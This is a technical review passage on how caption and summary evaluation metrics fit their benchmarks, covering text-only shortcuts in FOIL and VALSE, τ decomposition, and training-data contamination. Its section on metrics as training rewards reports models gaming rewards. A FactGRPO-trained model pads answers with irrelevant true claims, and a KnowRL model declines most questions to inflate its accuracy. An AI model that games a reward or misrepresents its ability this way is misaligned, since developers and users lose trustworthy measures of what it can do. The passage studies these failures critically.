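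Two video captioning metrics can also be much closer on a paired test than in their correlation with human annotations. Without references, EMScore scores 89.5 percent on the paired test ActivityNet-FOIL, and Rigel scores 96.2 percent. Their paragraph-level correlations with the human annotations of factual errors in ActivityNet-Fact are 0.253 and 0.636. Part of Rigel's lead may come from its training on human ratings of video captions, which EMScore did not have.

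Koyama and colleagues, Hirano and colleagues and *DISCODE* all include FOIL among their benchmarks, but none of them lists BISON.

### Detection and ranking in Kendall's τ

A correlation with human ratings can also hide the fact that a test is saturated. Zhang and colleagues show in their audit of caption benchmarks that Kendall's τ is the sum of two parts, one measuring how well a metric detects captions with the lowest human score and the other how well it ranks the rest.

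Human ratings contain many ties, so the audit uses a version of τ that allows for them. With C pairs in the same order, D pairs in the opposite order, n ratings and m different human scores:

τ = 2m(C − D) / ((m − 1)n²)

Let L be the ratings at the lowest score and A the ratings above it, with n_L and n_A members. A has m_A different scores. The pairs contribute to C − D as follows:

- Two ratings in L are tied, so they contribute nothing.
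- There are n_L × n_A pairs with one rating from each group. The metric orders a share of them correctly that equals its AUC for telling A from L. These pairs contribute n_L × n_A × (2 × AUC − 1).
- Pairs within A contribute τ_A × n_A² × (m_A − 1) / (2m_A), where τ_A is Kendall's τ computed on A alone.

Substituting these into the formula gives:

τ = w_det × (2 × AUC − 1) + w_rank × τ_A

w_det = (2m / (m − 1)) × (n_L × n_A / n²)

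w_rank = (m(m_A − 1) / ((m − 1)m_A)) × (n_A² / n²)

The weights depend only on the human ratings, so they are the same for every metric. Polaris has five possible scores, and 23.7 percent of its ratings are the lowest:

w_det = 2.5 × 0.237 × 0.763 = 0.45

w_rank = 0.9375 × 0.763² = 0.55

The best metric on Polaris in the audit is an LLM judge, InternVL3.5-8B, which takes the image and reference captions as input. Its AUC is 0.967, so detection contributes 0.45 × 0.934, or 0.42, to its total τ of 0.605. That is 70 percent of the total, and ranking contributes the other 0.18.

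Detection is easy on Polaris because most of the lowest-rated captions don't belong to the image. Zhang and colleagues tried scoring captions without using the image, by their CLIP similarity to the closest reference. On Polaris and Spica, this separated captions whose only rating was the lowest score from all the others with an AUC of 0.98. A metric with perfect detection and random ranking would have a τ of 0.45 on Polaris, about the same as BLEU-1.

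Perfect detection would raise the best metric's τ by 0.03. On Polaris, metrics other than simple word-overlap ones have AUCs from 0.96 to 0.97, a range that changes τ by at most 0.02. Their τ_A values range from 0.20 to 0.33, which changes τ by about 0.07. Most of the difference between these metrics therefore comes from ranking, even though detection accounts for most of each score.

The balance varies between datasets:

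| Dataset | Lowest ratings | Detection share of the best metric's τ | AUC range | τ_A range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polaris | 24% | 70% | 0.96–0.97 | 0.20–0.33 |
| Spica | 26% | 73% | 0.96–0.98 | 0.17–0.34 |
| Nebula | 26% | 68% | 0.98 | 0.17–0.33 |
| Composite | 28% | 61% | 0.82–0.91 | 0.43–0.53 |
| Flickr8k-Expert | 58% | 86% | 0.84–0.89 | 0.42–0.53 |
| Flickr8k-CF | 88% | 97% | 0.87–0.93 | 0.33–0.50 |

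Detection of the worst captions is close to saturated only on the three recent datasets, Polaris, Spica and Nebula. On the older ones, some metrics are still noticeably better at it than others.

Separating the two parts can change which metric ranks higher. On all three recent datasets, CLIPScore has a higher τ than BLEU-1 over all ratings, but a lower τ when captions with the lowest score are excluded. Zhang and colleagues suggest that BLEU-1 benefits from the wording of the references when it compares captions that all fit the image, while CLIPScore mainly distinguishes captions that fit from those that don't. When CLIPScore also gets references, most or all of its disadvantage disappears.

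The ranking part separates good metrics from mediocre ones, but not always the best from one another. On Polaris and Spica, the top metric is an LLM judge with references, and it is significantly ahead of every other ranked metric except the two other LLM judges with references. This holds both for all ratings and for only those above the lowest score. Polaris and Spica each separate fewer than half of the 28 possible pairs among the eight best metrics, and Nebula, the smallest dataset, separates almost none.

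Zhang and colleagues also propose order accuracy, which applies the paired design to human ratings. For two captions of the same image, they randomly split each caption's ratings into two halves and use the first halves to decide which caption people prefer. The metric gets a point for scoring that caption higher and half a point for a tie. The second halves provide a human baseline for the metric, since they contain as much information as the first. Differences between images cancel out, as in FOIL, but the captions can differ in ways other than a planted error.

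Order accuracy needs images with several rated captions, and the recent datasets have few such images. Polaris has 539 suitable pairs of captions and Spica has 308, compared with 14,605 in Flickr8k-Expert. With 539 pairs and an accuracy of 75 percent, the margin of error is almost 4 points. Order accuracy does not separate any two of the eight best metrics on either Polaris or Spica.

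## How can a metric fit the way a benchmark was built?

A metric can score well without checking a text against its source if a surface feature, which researchers call a shortcut, reveals the right answer. Planted errors can leave shortcuts, and summaries by real systems contain them too. A learned metric's training data may also include the test items. When developers use a metric as a training reward, the system under test can learn to exploit the metric's mistakes.

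### Solving FOIL without the images

In *Defoiling Foiled Image Captions*, Madhyastha, Wang and Specia (2018) trained a small neural network on the words of FOIL's captions, ignoring their order, and it classified 89.33 percent of the captions correctly without any image. A year earlier, Shekhar and colleagues had taken the 55.62 percent accuracy of their own text-only model as evidence that the wording of FOIL's captions reveals little about which ones are wrong.

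| Input to the classifier | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| General image features only | 50.01% |
| Caption words only | 89.33% |
| Words and general image features | 88.42% |
| Words and object counts from an automatic detector | 95.14% |
| Words and object counts from COCO's annotations | 96.45% |
| Majority of three people | 92.89% |

Replacing nouns can leave traces because some nouns are much more common than others. Suppose that 1,000 true captions mention a dog (900), a bird (90) or a bear (10). A program makes one foil from each caption, choosing either of the other two nouns with equal probability:

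| Noun | True captions | Foils |
|---|---|---|
| dog | 900 | 50 |
| bird | 90 | 455 |
| bear | 10 | 495 |

A classifier that accepts every dog and rejects every bird and bear is right on 1,850 of the 2,000 captions, or 92.5 percent. FOIL used a captioning model to keep the likelier foils, so the real pattern is less simple. But the classifier clearly relied on single words. Madhyastha and colleagues estimated how much each word contributed to its decisions and found that the replaced noun mattered most in 96.56 percent of cases. Keeping the training and test replacements separate doesn't prevent this, because a noun that occurs mostly in foils is evidence of a foil whatever word it replaced.

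The two classifiers with object counts may have beaten the human majority without understanding the photographs better. FOIL's program used a replacement only if the object was missing from COCO's annotations, so a classifier that has those annotations can reject a caption whose noun isn't among them. People who saw an open laptop accepted the word "keyboard", which the benchmark counts as an error. Madhyastha and colleagues mention mistakes by the human raters as one possible reason for the high score, and the similarity between their object counts and the information used to build FOIL as another.

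They did not detect the same bias in related datasets that replace verbs, adjectives, adverbs or prepositions.

### Why paired tests are only partly protected

The word-frequency shortcut mainly helps models trained on FOIL's labels. CLIPScore was never trained on them, so it could not learn that a caption with "bear" is probably a foil. Developers who train a metric on FOIL need to test it elsewhere, as Gomes and colleagues did with nocaps-FOIL.

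But a replaced noun can also make a caption less plausible, which a language model can detect without training on FOIL. In *VALSE*, Parcalabescu, Cafagna and colleagues (2021) gave GPT-2, a text-only language model, pairs of true and false captions from FOIL. GPT-2 assigned the higher probability to the true caption in 80.7 percent of pairs. CLIP, which uses the image as well, picked the true caption in 88.8 percent.

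These two averages don't show how much CLIP relied on the image. GPT-2 was wrong on 19.3 percent of the pairs. If CLIP was right on every pair that GPT-2 got right, it was right on only 42 percent of the others, slightly worse than guessing:

(88.8 − 80.7) / 19.3 = 0.42

If CLIP's and GPT-2's mistakes were unrelated, CLIP was right on about 89 percent of the pairs that GPT-2 got wrong. Reporting a metric's accuracy on those pairs would show whether such an estimate is close. CLIP's result on BISON, where the wording can't help, is separate evidence that it uses images.

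Metrics that use the probability of a caption's wording are the most exposed to this shortcut. LLM judges may also be exposed, since a language model can detect an odd sentence.

### Repairing the distractors

Shortcuts of this kind are common in other caption benchmarks. *SugarCrepe* (Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) examined three benchmarks in which a program makes false captions by replacing, swapping or shuffling words. One such caption was "The grass is eating the horse." Two text-only models, one that rates plausibility and one that rates grammar, chose between the captions in each pair. On 9 of the 10 tasks, one of them beat the best of 17 CLIP models.

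Hsieh and colleagues then built a replacement, SugarCrepe, in three steps:

1. ChatGPT wrote false captions for COCO photographs, with instructions to keep them sensible and grammatical.
2. People removed the ones that happened to be true.
3. A program balanced the rest against both text-only models. For each pair, it calculated how much each model preferred the true caption. It then grouped the pairs by these two margins and matched each group with the group that had the opposite margins. If 300 pairs favored the true caption by certain margins and 100 favored the false caption by the same margins, it kept 100 of each.

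The final benchmark has 7,512 pairs. The program selected them so that the two text-only models' preferences cancel out, so both models necessarily score about 50 percent. A different text-only model might still detect a clue that these two missed.

NegCLIP, a method that trains CLIP on false captions alongside true ones, gives better evidence that the repair mattered. Hsieh and colleagues tested it on SugarCrepe and on a set of false captions made from the same COCO captions with the older methods, which also produced the false captions used in training.

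| Test | Ordinary fine-tuning | NegCLIP with the same kind of error | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaced words, older methods | 77.1% | 94.5% | 95.3% |
| Replaced words, SugarCrepe | 84.8% | 88.3% | 98.7% |
| Swapped words, older methods | 68.8% | 94.5% | 100% |
| Swapped words, SugarCrepe | 70.8% | 76.2% | 99.5% |

On the older kind of test, NegCLIP closed 96 percent of the gap to human accuracy for replaced words and 82 percent for swapped words. On SugarCrepe, it closed only 25 and 19 percent of the gap, respectively. Training on captions with an inserted "not" or "no" raised accuracy on such captions from 61.2 to 99.5 percent, but raised accuracy on SugarCrepe's captions with an added object or attribute only from 85.6 to 85.8 percent. SugarCrepe leaves out negation because the word "not" alone would reveal the false caption.

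Hsieh and colleagues conclude that NegCLIP learned to recognize artifacts of the older methods. It may also have learned some real distinctions that those methods test, but most of the improvement did not carry over to false captions made in another way.

Parcalabescu and colleagues tried to prevent shortcuts in their benchmark, VALSE, while making the foils. They kept word frequencies similar in true and false captions. For relations and actions, they used language models to suggest replacements that fit the sentence. For plurals and relations, they also used an entailment classifier to remove foils that didn't contradict the original caption. Three people then checked every pair. A pair passed if at least two of them accepted only the true caption, and 87.7 percent did.

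The table shows how often GPT-2 and CLIP preferred the true caption on some of VALSE's tests:

| What the foil changes | GPT-2 (text only) | CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Singular or plural | 51.9% | 56.2% |
| Number of objects (balanced set) | 51.6% | 62.1% |
| Whether an object is present | 58.0% | 66.9% |
| Action | 66.8% | 75.6% |
| Spatial relation | 75.0% | 64.3% |
| Who does what to whom | 76.9% | 68.6% |

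The repair worked well for numbers and plurals, where either version of the caption is plausible, but less well for relations and actions. Swapping the participants can produce "A ball throws a tennis player", which is obviously wrong even without a picture. GPT-2 did better than CLIP on the relation and action tests, so a metric would have to score well above 75 percent to show that it was using the image.

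Removing implausible foils makes a benchmark harder to solve from the text alone, but it doesn't make the remaining errors more typical of captioning systems. These systems sometimes write implausible sentences too, and a metric that catches them is useful.

### Shortcuts in human-labeled summaries

Summaries by real systems have no planted words, but surface features still predict their labels. Systems that copy long passages from an article make fewer errors than systems that paraphrase, as Pointer-Generator's results in FRANK illustrate. A metric that rewards copying can therefore agree fairly well with the labels. *Spurious Correlations in Reference-Free Evaluation of Text Generation* (2022) found that "density", a measure of how much of a summary consists of long copied passages, performed about as well as metrics trained to detect unfaithful summaries.

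Unlike the shortcut in FOIL, this one also works outside the benchmark, because copying is less likely than paraphrasing to introduce errors. But a metric that relies on copying will penalize accurate paraphrases and miss errors made by joining copied phrases incorrectly.

Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, tested how well such features predict human labels. They trained a small neural network to predict the labels from shared word pairs, shared names, average similarity between sentences, the proportions of new words and new sentences, and the length of the source relative to the summary. The training data included FRANK, while the test data came from other collections, mostly of text by newer language models.

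They then sorted the test summaries by how well the network did:

- **Easy:** the network was right and fairly confident.
- **Medium:** it was unsure, whether right or wrong.
- **Hard:** it was wrong and fairly confident.

All six metrics tested had their highest AUC on the easy summaries and did worse on the hard ones. AUC fell most for QuestEval and SummaC-Conv, and less for UniEval, MiniCheck and an LLM judge using GPT-4o-mini.

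Some of this drop would occur even with a perfect metric, because wrong human labels end up disproportionately in the hard group. Suppose that 10 percent of the labels are wrong and the network predicts the true label 75 percent of the time, independently of the labeling mistakes. The network then disagrees with the human label in 30 percent of cases:

0.75 × 0.10 + 0.25 × 0.90 = 0.30

The label is wrong in a quarter of the cases where the network and the label disagree (0.075 / 0.30), but in less than 4 percent of the cases where they agree. A perfect metric would therefore appear 75 percent accurate when they disagree and 96 percent accurate when they agree. Researchers would need to relabel the hard summaries carefully to measure how much metrics depend on surface features.

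### Harmless edits and empty phrases

Editing a summary and comparing its scores before and after avoids most of this problem. Ramprasad and Wallace started with inconsistent summaries that people had corrected with as few changes as possible. They also had a GPT-4 model rewrite the summaries in ways that should not affect their accuracy, such as reordering sentences, using synonyms or simplifying the wording. They checked only some of the rewrites, so a few may contain new errors.

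A good metric should give the corrected summary a higher score and barely change its score for the harmless changes. Only the LLM judge did both consistently. QuestEval's scores hardly changed after corrections. UniEval and MiniCheck often gave lower scores when a rewrite expressed the same meaning with a negative, such as "did not realize" instead of "mistakenly believed".

Four of the metrics also gave faulty summaries much higher scores when an irrelevant but correct sentence from the source was added. In many cases, the increase was at least as large as the increase from correcting an error. Whether any increase is a mistake depends on the labeling rule. Under FRANK's averaging, adding a correct sentence to a summary with one right and one wrong sentence should raise its score from 0.50 to 0.67, while correcting the wrong sentence should raise it to 1. Under the strict rule, the addition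 should not change the score. Under either rule, the addition should raise the score less than the correction does.

Ramprasad and Wallace then looked for phrases that raise scores without adding content. They searched the highest-scoring summaries for common word pairs and chose "the document discusses". They also tried a sentence asserting that the summary agrees with the document. On their own, these phrases scored more than 0.2 higher than the real summaries on SummaC-Conv, UniEval, AlignScore and MiniCheck. Adding them to the end of a summary raised its score by 0.10 to 0.15, about as much as a factual correction. In an extreme example that the researchers selected, MiniCheck's score for a claim about water having "structural memory" rose from 0.005 to 0.49.

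Ordinary summarizers rarely write such phrases, so this weakness may not affect how the metrics rank them. It becomes a problem if someone tries to raise a score, or if a training process finds the phrases by trial and error.

The phrases barely changed the LLM judge's scores, but the judge made more errors when a document contained a false fact. Ramprasad and Wallace gave it documents based on Wikipedia in which a fact had been changed, so a summary was supported only if it repeated the changed fact. The judge scored the unsupported summary higher in 3.1 percent of cases, compared with 0.2 percent when the document was accurate. The average gap between its scores for supported and unsupported summaries also shrank.

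The judge still ranked about 97 percent of the pairs correctly, so it hadn't simply ignored the documents, and the result comes from one small model. But a rate 15 times higher is a reason for caution with fiction, outdated articles or news from after the judge's training.

### Test samples in the training data

A learned metric can fit a benchmark more directly if it was trained on the benchmark's human ratings. In an audit of caption benchmarks, Zhang and colleagues compared the images pixel by pixel and the captions word for word across three recent collections, Polaris, Nebula and Spica, which draw on shared images.

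| Training set | Metrics trained on it | Share of Polaris test samples | Share of Nebula test samples | Share of Spica test samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polaris | Polos | 0% | 24.4% | 43.3% |
| Nebula | DENEB | 50.2% | 0% | 0% |
| Spica | Pearl, Rigel | 68.4% | 0.1% | 2.2% |

Each sample in Polaris and Spica is one person's rating of a caption. Of the Polaris test samples, 68.4 percent also appear in Spica's training set. They cover only 32 percent of the test set's image-caption pairs, because the duplicated pairs have more ratings than the others. The average rating was identical in both sets for 96.7 percent of the duplicated pairs, so Spica's training data includes the human ratings for much of the Polaris test set.

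To measure the effect, Zhang and colleagues retrained Pearl and DENEB without any sample whose image and caption appear in a test set. Pearl's Kendall τ (×100) on Polaris fell from 61.32 to 57.61.

That drop alone doesn't prove that Pearl had memorized the answers, because it also had 13.7 percent less data to learn from. The researchers therefore compared two groups of Polaris test samples, those duplicated in the original training data and those whose images were not in it at all:

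duplicate-specific gain = gain on duplicated samples − gain on samples with unseen images

They also trained a matched control for Pearl. For this version, they removed as many samples as for the deduplicated one, with similar ratings and numbers of annotators. None of the removed samples appeared in a test set, so the control kept the duplicates.

| Comparison with the deduplicated version | Gain on duplicated samples | Gain on unseen images | Duplicate-specific gain (95% interval) |
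|---|---|---|---|
| Pearl, original training data | 6.45 | 1.20 | 5.24 (4.08 to 6.42) |
| Pearl, matched control | 7.37 | 0.18 | 7.19 (6.09 to 8.31) |
| DENEB, original training data | 0.92 | 0.59 | 0.33 (−0.10 to 0.76) |

Memorization explains Pearl's drop better than the smaller amount of data does. The matched control did much better than the deduplicated version on the duplicated samples and about the same on unseen images. If the amount of data had caused the drop, both should have done about equally badly. Pearl's advantage on duplicated samples also grew from 2.5 to 10.4 points as training continued, while its results on all other samples hardly changed.

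DENEB's advantage stayed below one point, although half of the Polaris test samples were in its training data. One likely reason is that Nebula stores one average rating per pair. Spica stores every rating separately, so Pearl saw each duplicated pair an average of 6.4 times in each pass through the data. The type of model also matters. In a separate experiment, a small neural network gained 8.4 points from the duplicates in Spica and 3.2 from those in Nebula, but a simple linear model gained only about 2 from either. We therefore can't tell from the amount of overlap alone how much a particular score is inflated.

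Duplicates can change which metric ranks first. Pearl with its original training data would beat every ranked metric on Polaris in 99.8 percent of random resamples of the images, but it comes 12th without the duplicates.

The papers that introduced these metrics mostly avoided the problem because each tested its metric on sets with almost no overlap. The risk arises when later papers reuse an older metric on a newer test set or combine several training sets. BEiTScore, for example, was trained and tested on both Polaris and Nebula. Zhang and colleagues did not retrain it and don't claim its scores are inflated.

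FOIL has almost no duplicated samples, but 85 percent of its test samples show a photograph that also appears in Spica's training set with a different caption. Pearl and Rigel were trained on Spica, so FOIL tests them mostly on photographs from their training data. The audit found no evidence that this overlap in photographs alone helps a metric, though it couldn't rule out an effect of a few points on Polaris.

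### A five-rule protocol

Zhang and colleagues propose five rules for comparing learned caption metrics:

1. Rank a metric on a test set only if its training data contain none of that set's samples. If necessary, retrain it without them. If that isn't possible, list the metric without a rank.
2. Report separately how well it detects the worst captions and how well it ranks the others.
3. Compare metrics on the same random resamples of images, correct for the number of comparisons, and say which metrics the test can't separate from the best one.
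4. Train each learned metric at least three times, report the average and explain how the final version was selected.
5. Show how well human ratings do on the same samples, without treating this as an upper limit.

The fourth rule matters because scores can change considerably during training. On Flickr8k-Expert, scores from different stages of a single Pearl training run varied by up to 5 points.

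The first rule is harder to apply to LLM judges. The three that lead on the recent test sets use open models, but the models' developers have not documented every training image. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have been trained on the test photographs and their reference captions, but consider it much less likely that the training data included the human ratings. Even so, Pearl must meet a stricter standard under the protocol than the judges that outrank it.

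### Using a metric as a training reward

A metric that works well for comparing existing texts may stop working when a system is trained to raise its score. Suppose that the score M is a text's true quality T plus an unrelated error E, and that both follow bell curves. Choosing a text with a high score then yields this expected improvement in quality:

expected quality gain = score gain × var(T) / (var(T) + var(E))

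If quality and the metric's error vary equally, a text that scores 2 points above the mean is typically only 1 point better than the mean in quality. Training a system on the metric can widen this gap, because the system can learn to produce texts that increase only the error. For example, a summarizer rewarded by MiniCheck might learn to add "the document discusses" to every summary.

Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, reproduced five methods for training language models to be more factual. These methods mostly concern general questions and biographies, so the source is usually a set of web pages or a known answer instead of a supplied document. One of them, FactGRPO, splits each answer into claims and searches for evidence. If T now stands for the number of claims and S for the number with support, the main part of its reward is:

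reward = S / (T + 1)

An answer with three supported claims out of five earns a reward of 0.50. If the model adds five true claims about something else, the reward rises to 8/11, or 0.73. In FactGRPO's released configuration, relevance to the question can add at most 0.1.

When asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, one trained model wrote that it had no information about him, then described what garden designers do. The answer scored 0.93 for factuality and zero for relevance. The model was an early version trained without the relevance part of the reward, but Amatya and colleagues found that adding that part made no measurable difference.

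VeriScore, the metric used to evaluate all five methods, has the same weakness and also counts repeated claims. In one biography, it gave separate credit for two nearly identical statements that a woman was a community leader. For methods that write long answers, filtering out irrelevant claims lowered precision, the share of claims with support, by 4 to 7 points on biographies and 11 to 15 points on other factual prompts. These drops are probably overestimates, since two human annotators judged only 55 percent of the claims the filter removed to be irrelevant.

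Amatya and colleagues show that FactGRPO's reward has flaws a model can exploit, but not that training made the model exploit them, though they describe its behavior as reward hacking (exploiting flaws in the reward). Supported but irrelevant claims appeared in 36 percent of FactGRPO's biographies, at the low end of the 36 to 46 percent range for methods that write long answers. The researchers ran only about a tenth of the published training, and the average reward barely changed. Longer training could have a different effect.

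KnowRL, another of the five methods, provides a clearer case of a score rising without any gain in ability. Its reward includes +2 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and +1 for declining to answer. If the model has a probability p of being right, the expected reward for answering is:

2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1

Declining is therefore the better choice whenever p is below two thirds. On 500 difficult factual questions, the model released by KnowRL's developers declined 93 percent of the time, compared with 10.2 percent before training. Its reported accuracy rose from 2.00 to 5.71 percent because the calculation leaves out declined questions. The number of correct answers fell from nine to two, so the higher accuracy doesn't mean that the model knows more.

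When Amatya and colleagues applied all five methods to the same 8-billion-parameter model, none substantially improved factuality. FAITH had the highest precision on biographies, but its answers were about three words long and averaged 0.4 supported claims. They were short mainly because the model had been trained on short answers before the reward was used.

Wan and Bansal's results with CLIPBERTScore suggest that a metric can still be a useful reward for training. People judged the trained system's output, so the evidence did not depend on the metric.

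### Checks for telling fit from ability

A **text-only baseline** is a model that reads the caption without the image, or the summary without the article. If it beats guessing, the benchmark contains clues that don't require checking the text against the image or article. A low score from one model doesn't rule out such clues. One text-only model scored 55.62 percent on FOIL using an LSTM, a type of neural network that reads words in order, while Madhyastha and colleagues reached 85.07 percent with a model of the same type. A language model with no training on the benchmark is also a useful baseline because it can detect implausible wording.

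A **shallow-feature baseline**, a classifier that uses only word overlap, length and similar features, shows how much of a metric's score needs no closer comparison with the source. On FRANK, the baseline should also include whether a summary comes from CNN/DM or XSum, since that alone yields an AUC of about 0.76. For learned metrics, a linear model on the same embeddings serves a similar purpose. On the three recent caption test sets, Zhang and colleagues found no significant difference between Polos, which has a more complex design, and a linear model that used the same CLIP features.

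Testing a metric on an unseen benchmark that was built differently can reveal whether it has fit the way the first was built. The image network that Wan and Bansal trained on WikiHow did best of the image metrics on their own human-labeled set but did poorly on FOIL and BISON. A second benchmark is less informative if it shares material with the first. Spica's test set contains nearly all of Nebula's, so good results on both are little more evidence than good results on one. The labeling method should differ too, because a metric that imitates annotators' habit of averaging would do well on any set labeled the same way.

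Deduplicating training data by file name is unreliable. Spica's 75,535 image identifiers refer to only 61,571 different images, and 39 percent of its test images also appear in its training set under another identifier. Comparing pixels and captions catches nearly all duplicated samples. When Zhang and colleagues also searched for near-identical images and captions, the four largest overlaps grew by less than one percentage point. If a judge's training data are not public, testers can use photographs and articles that appeared after its training ended.
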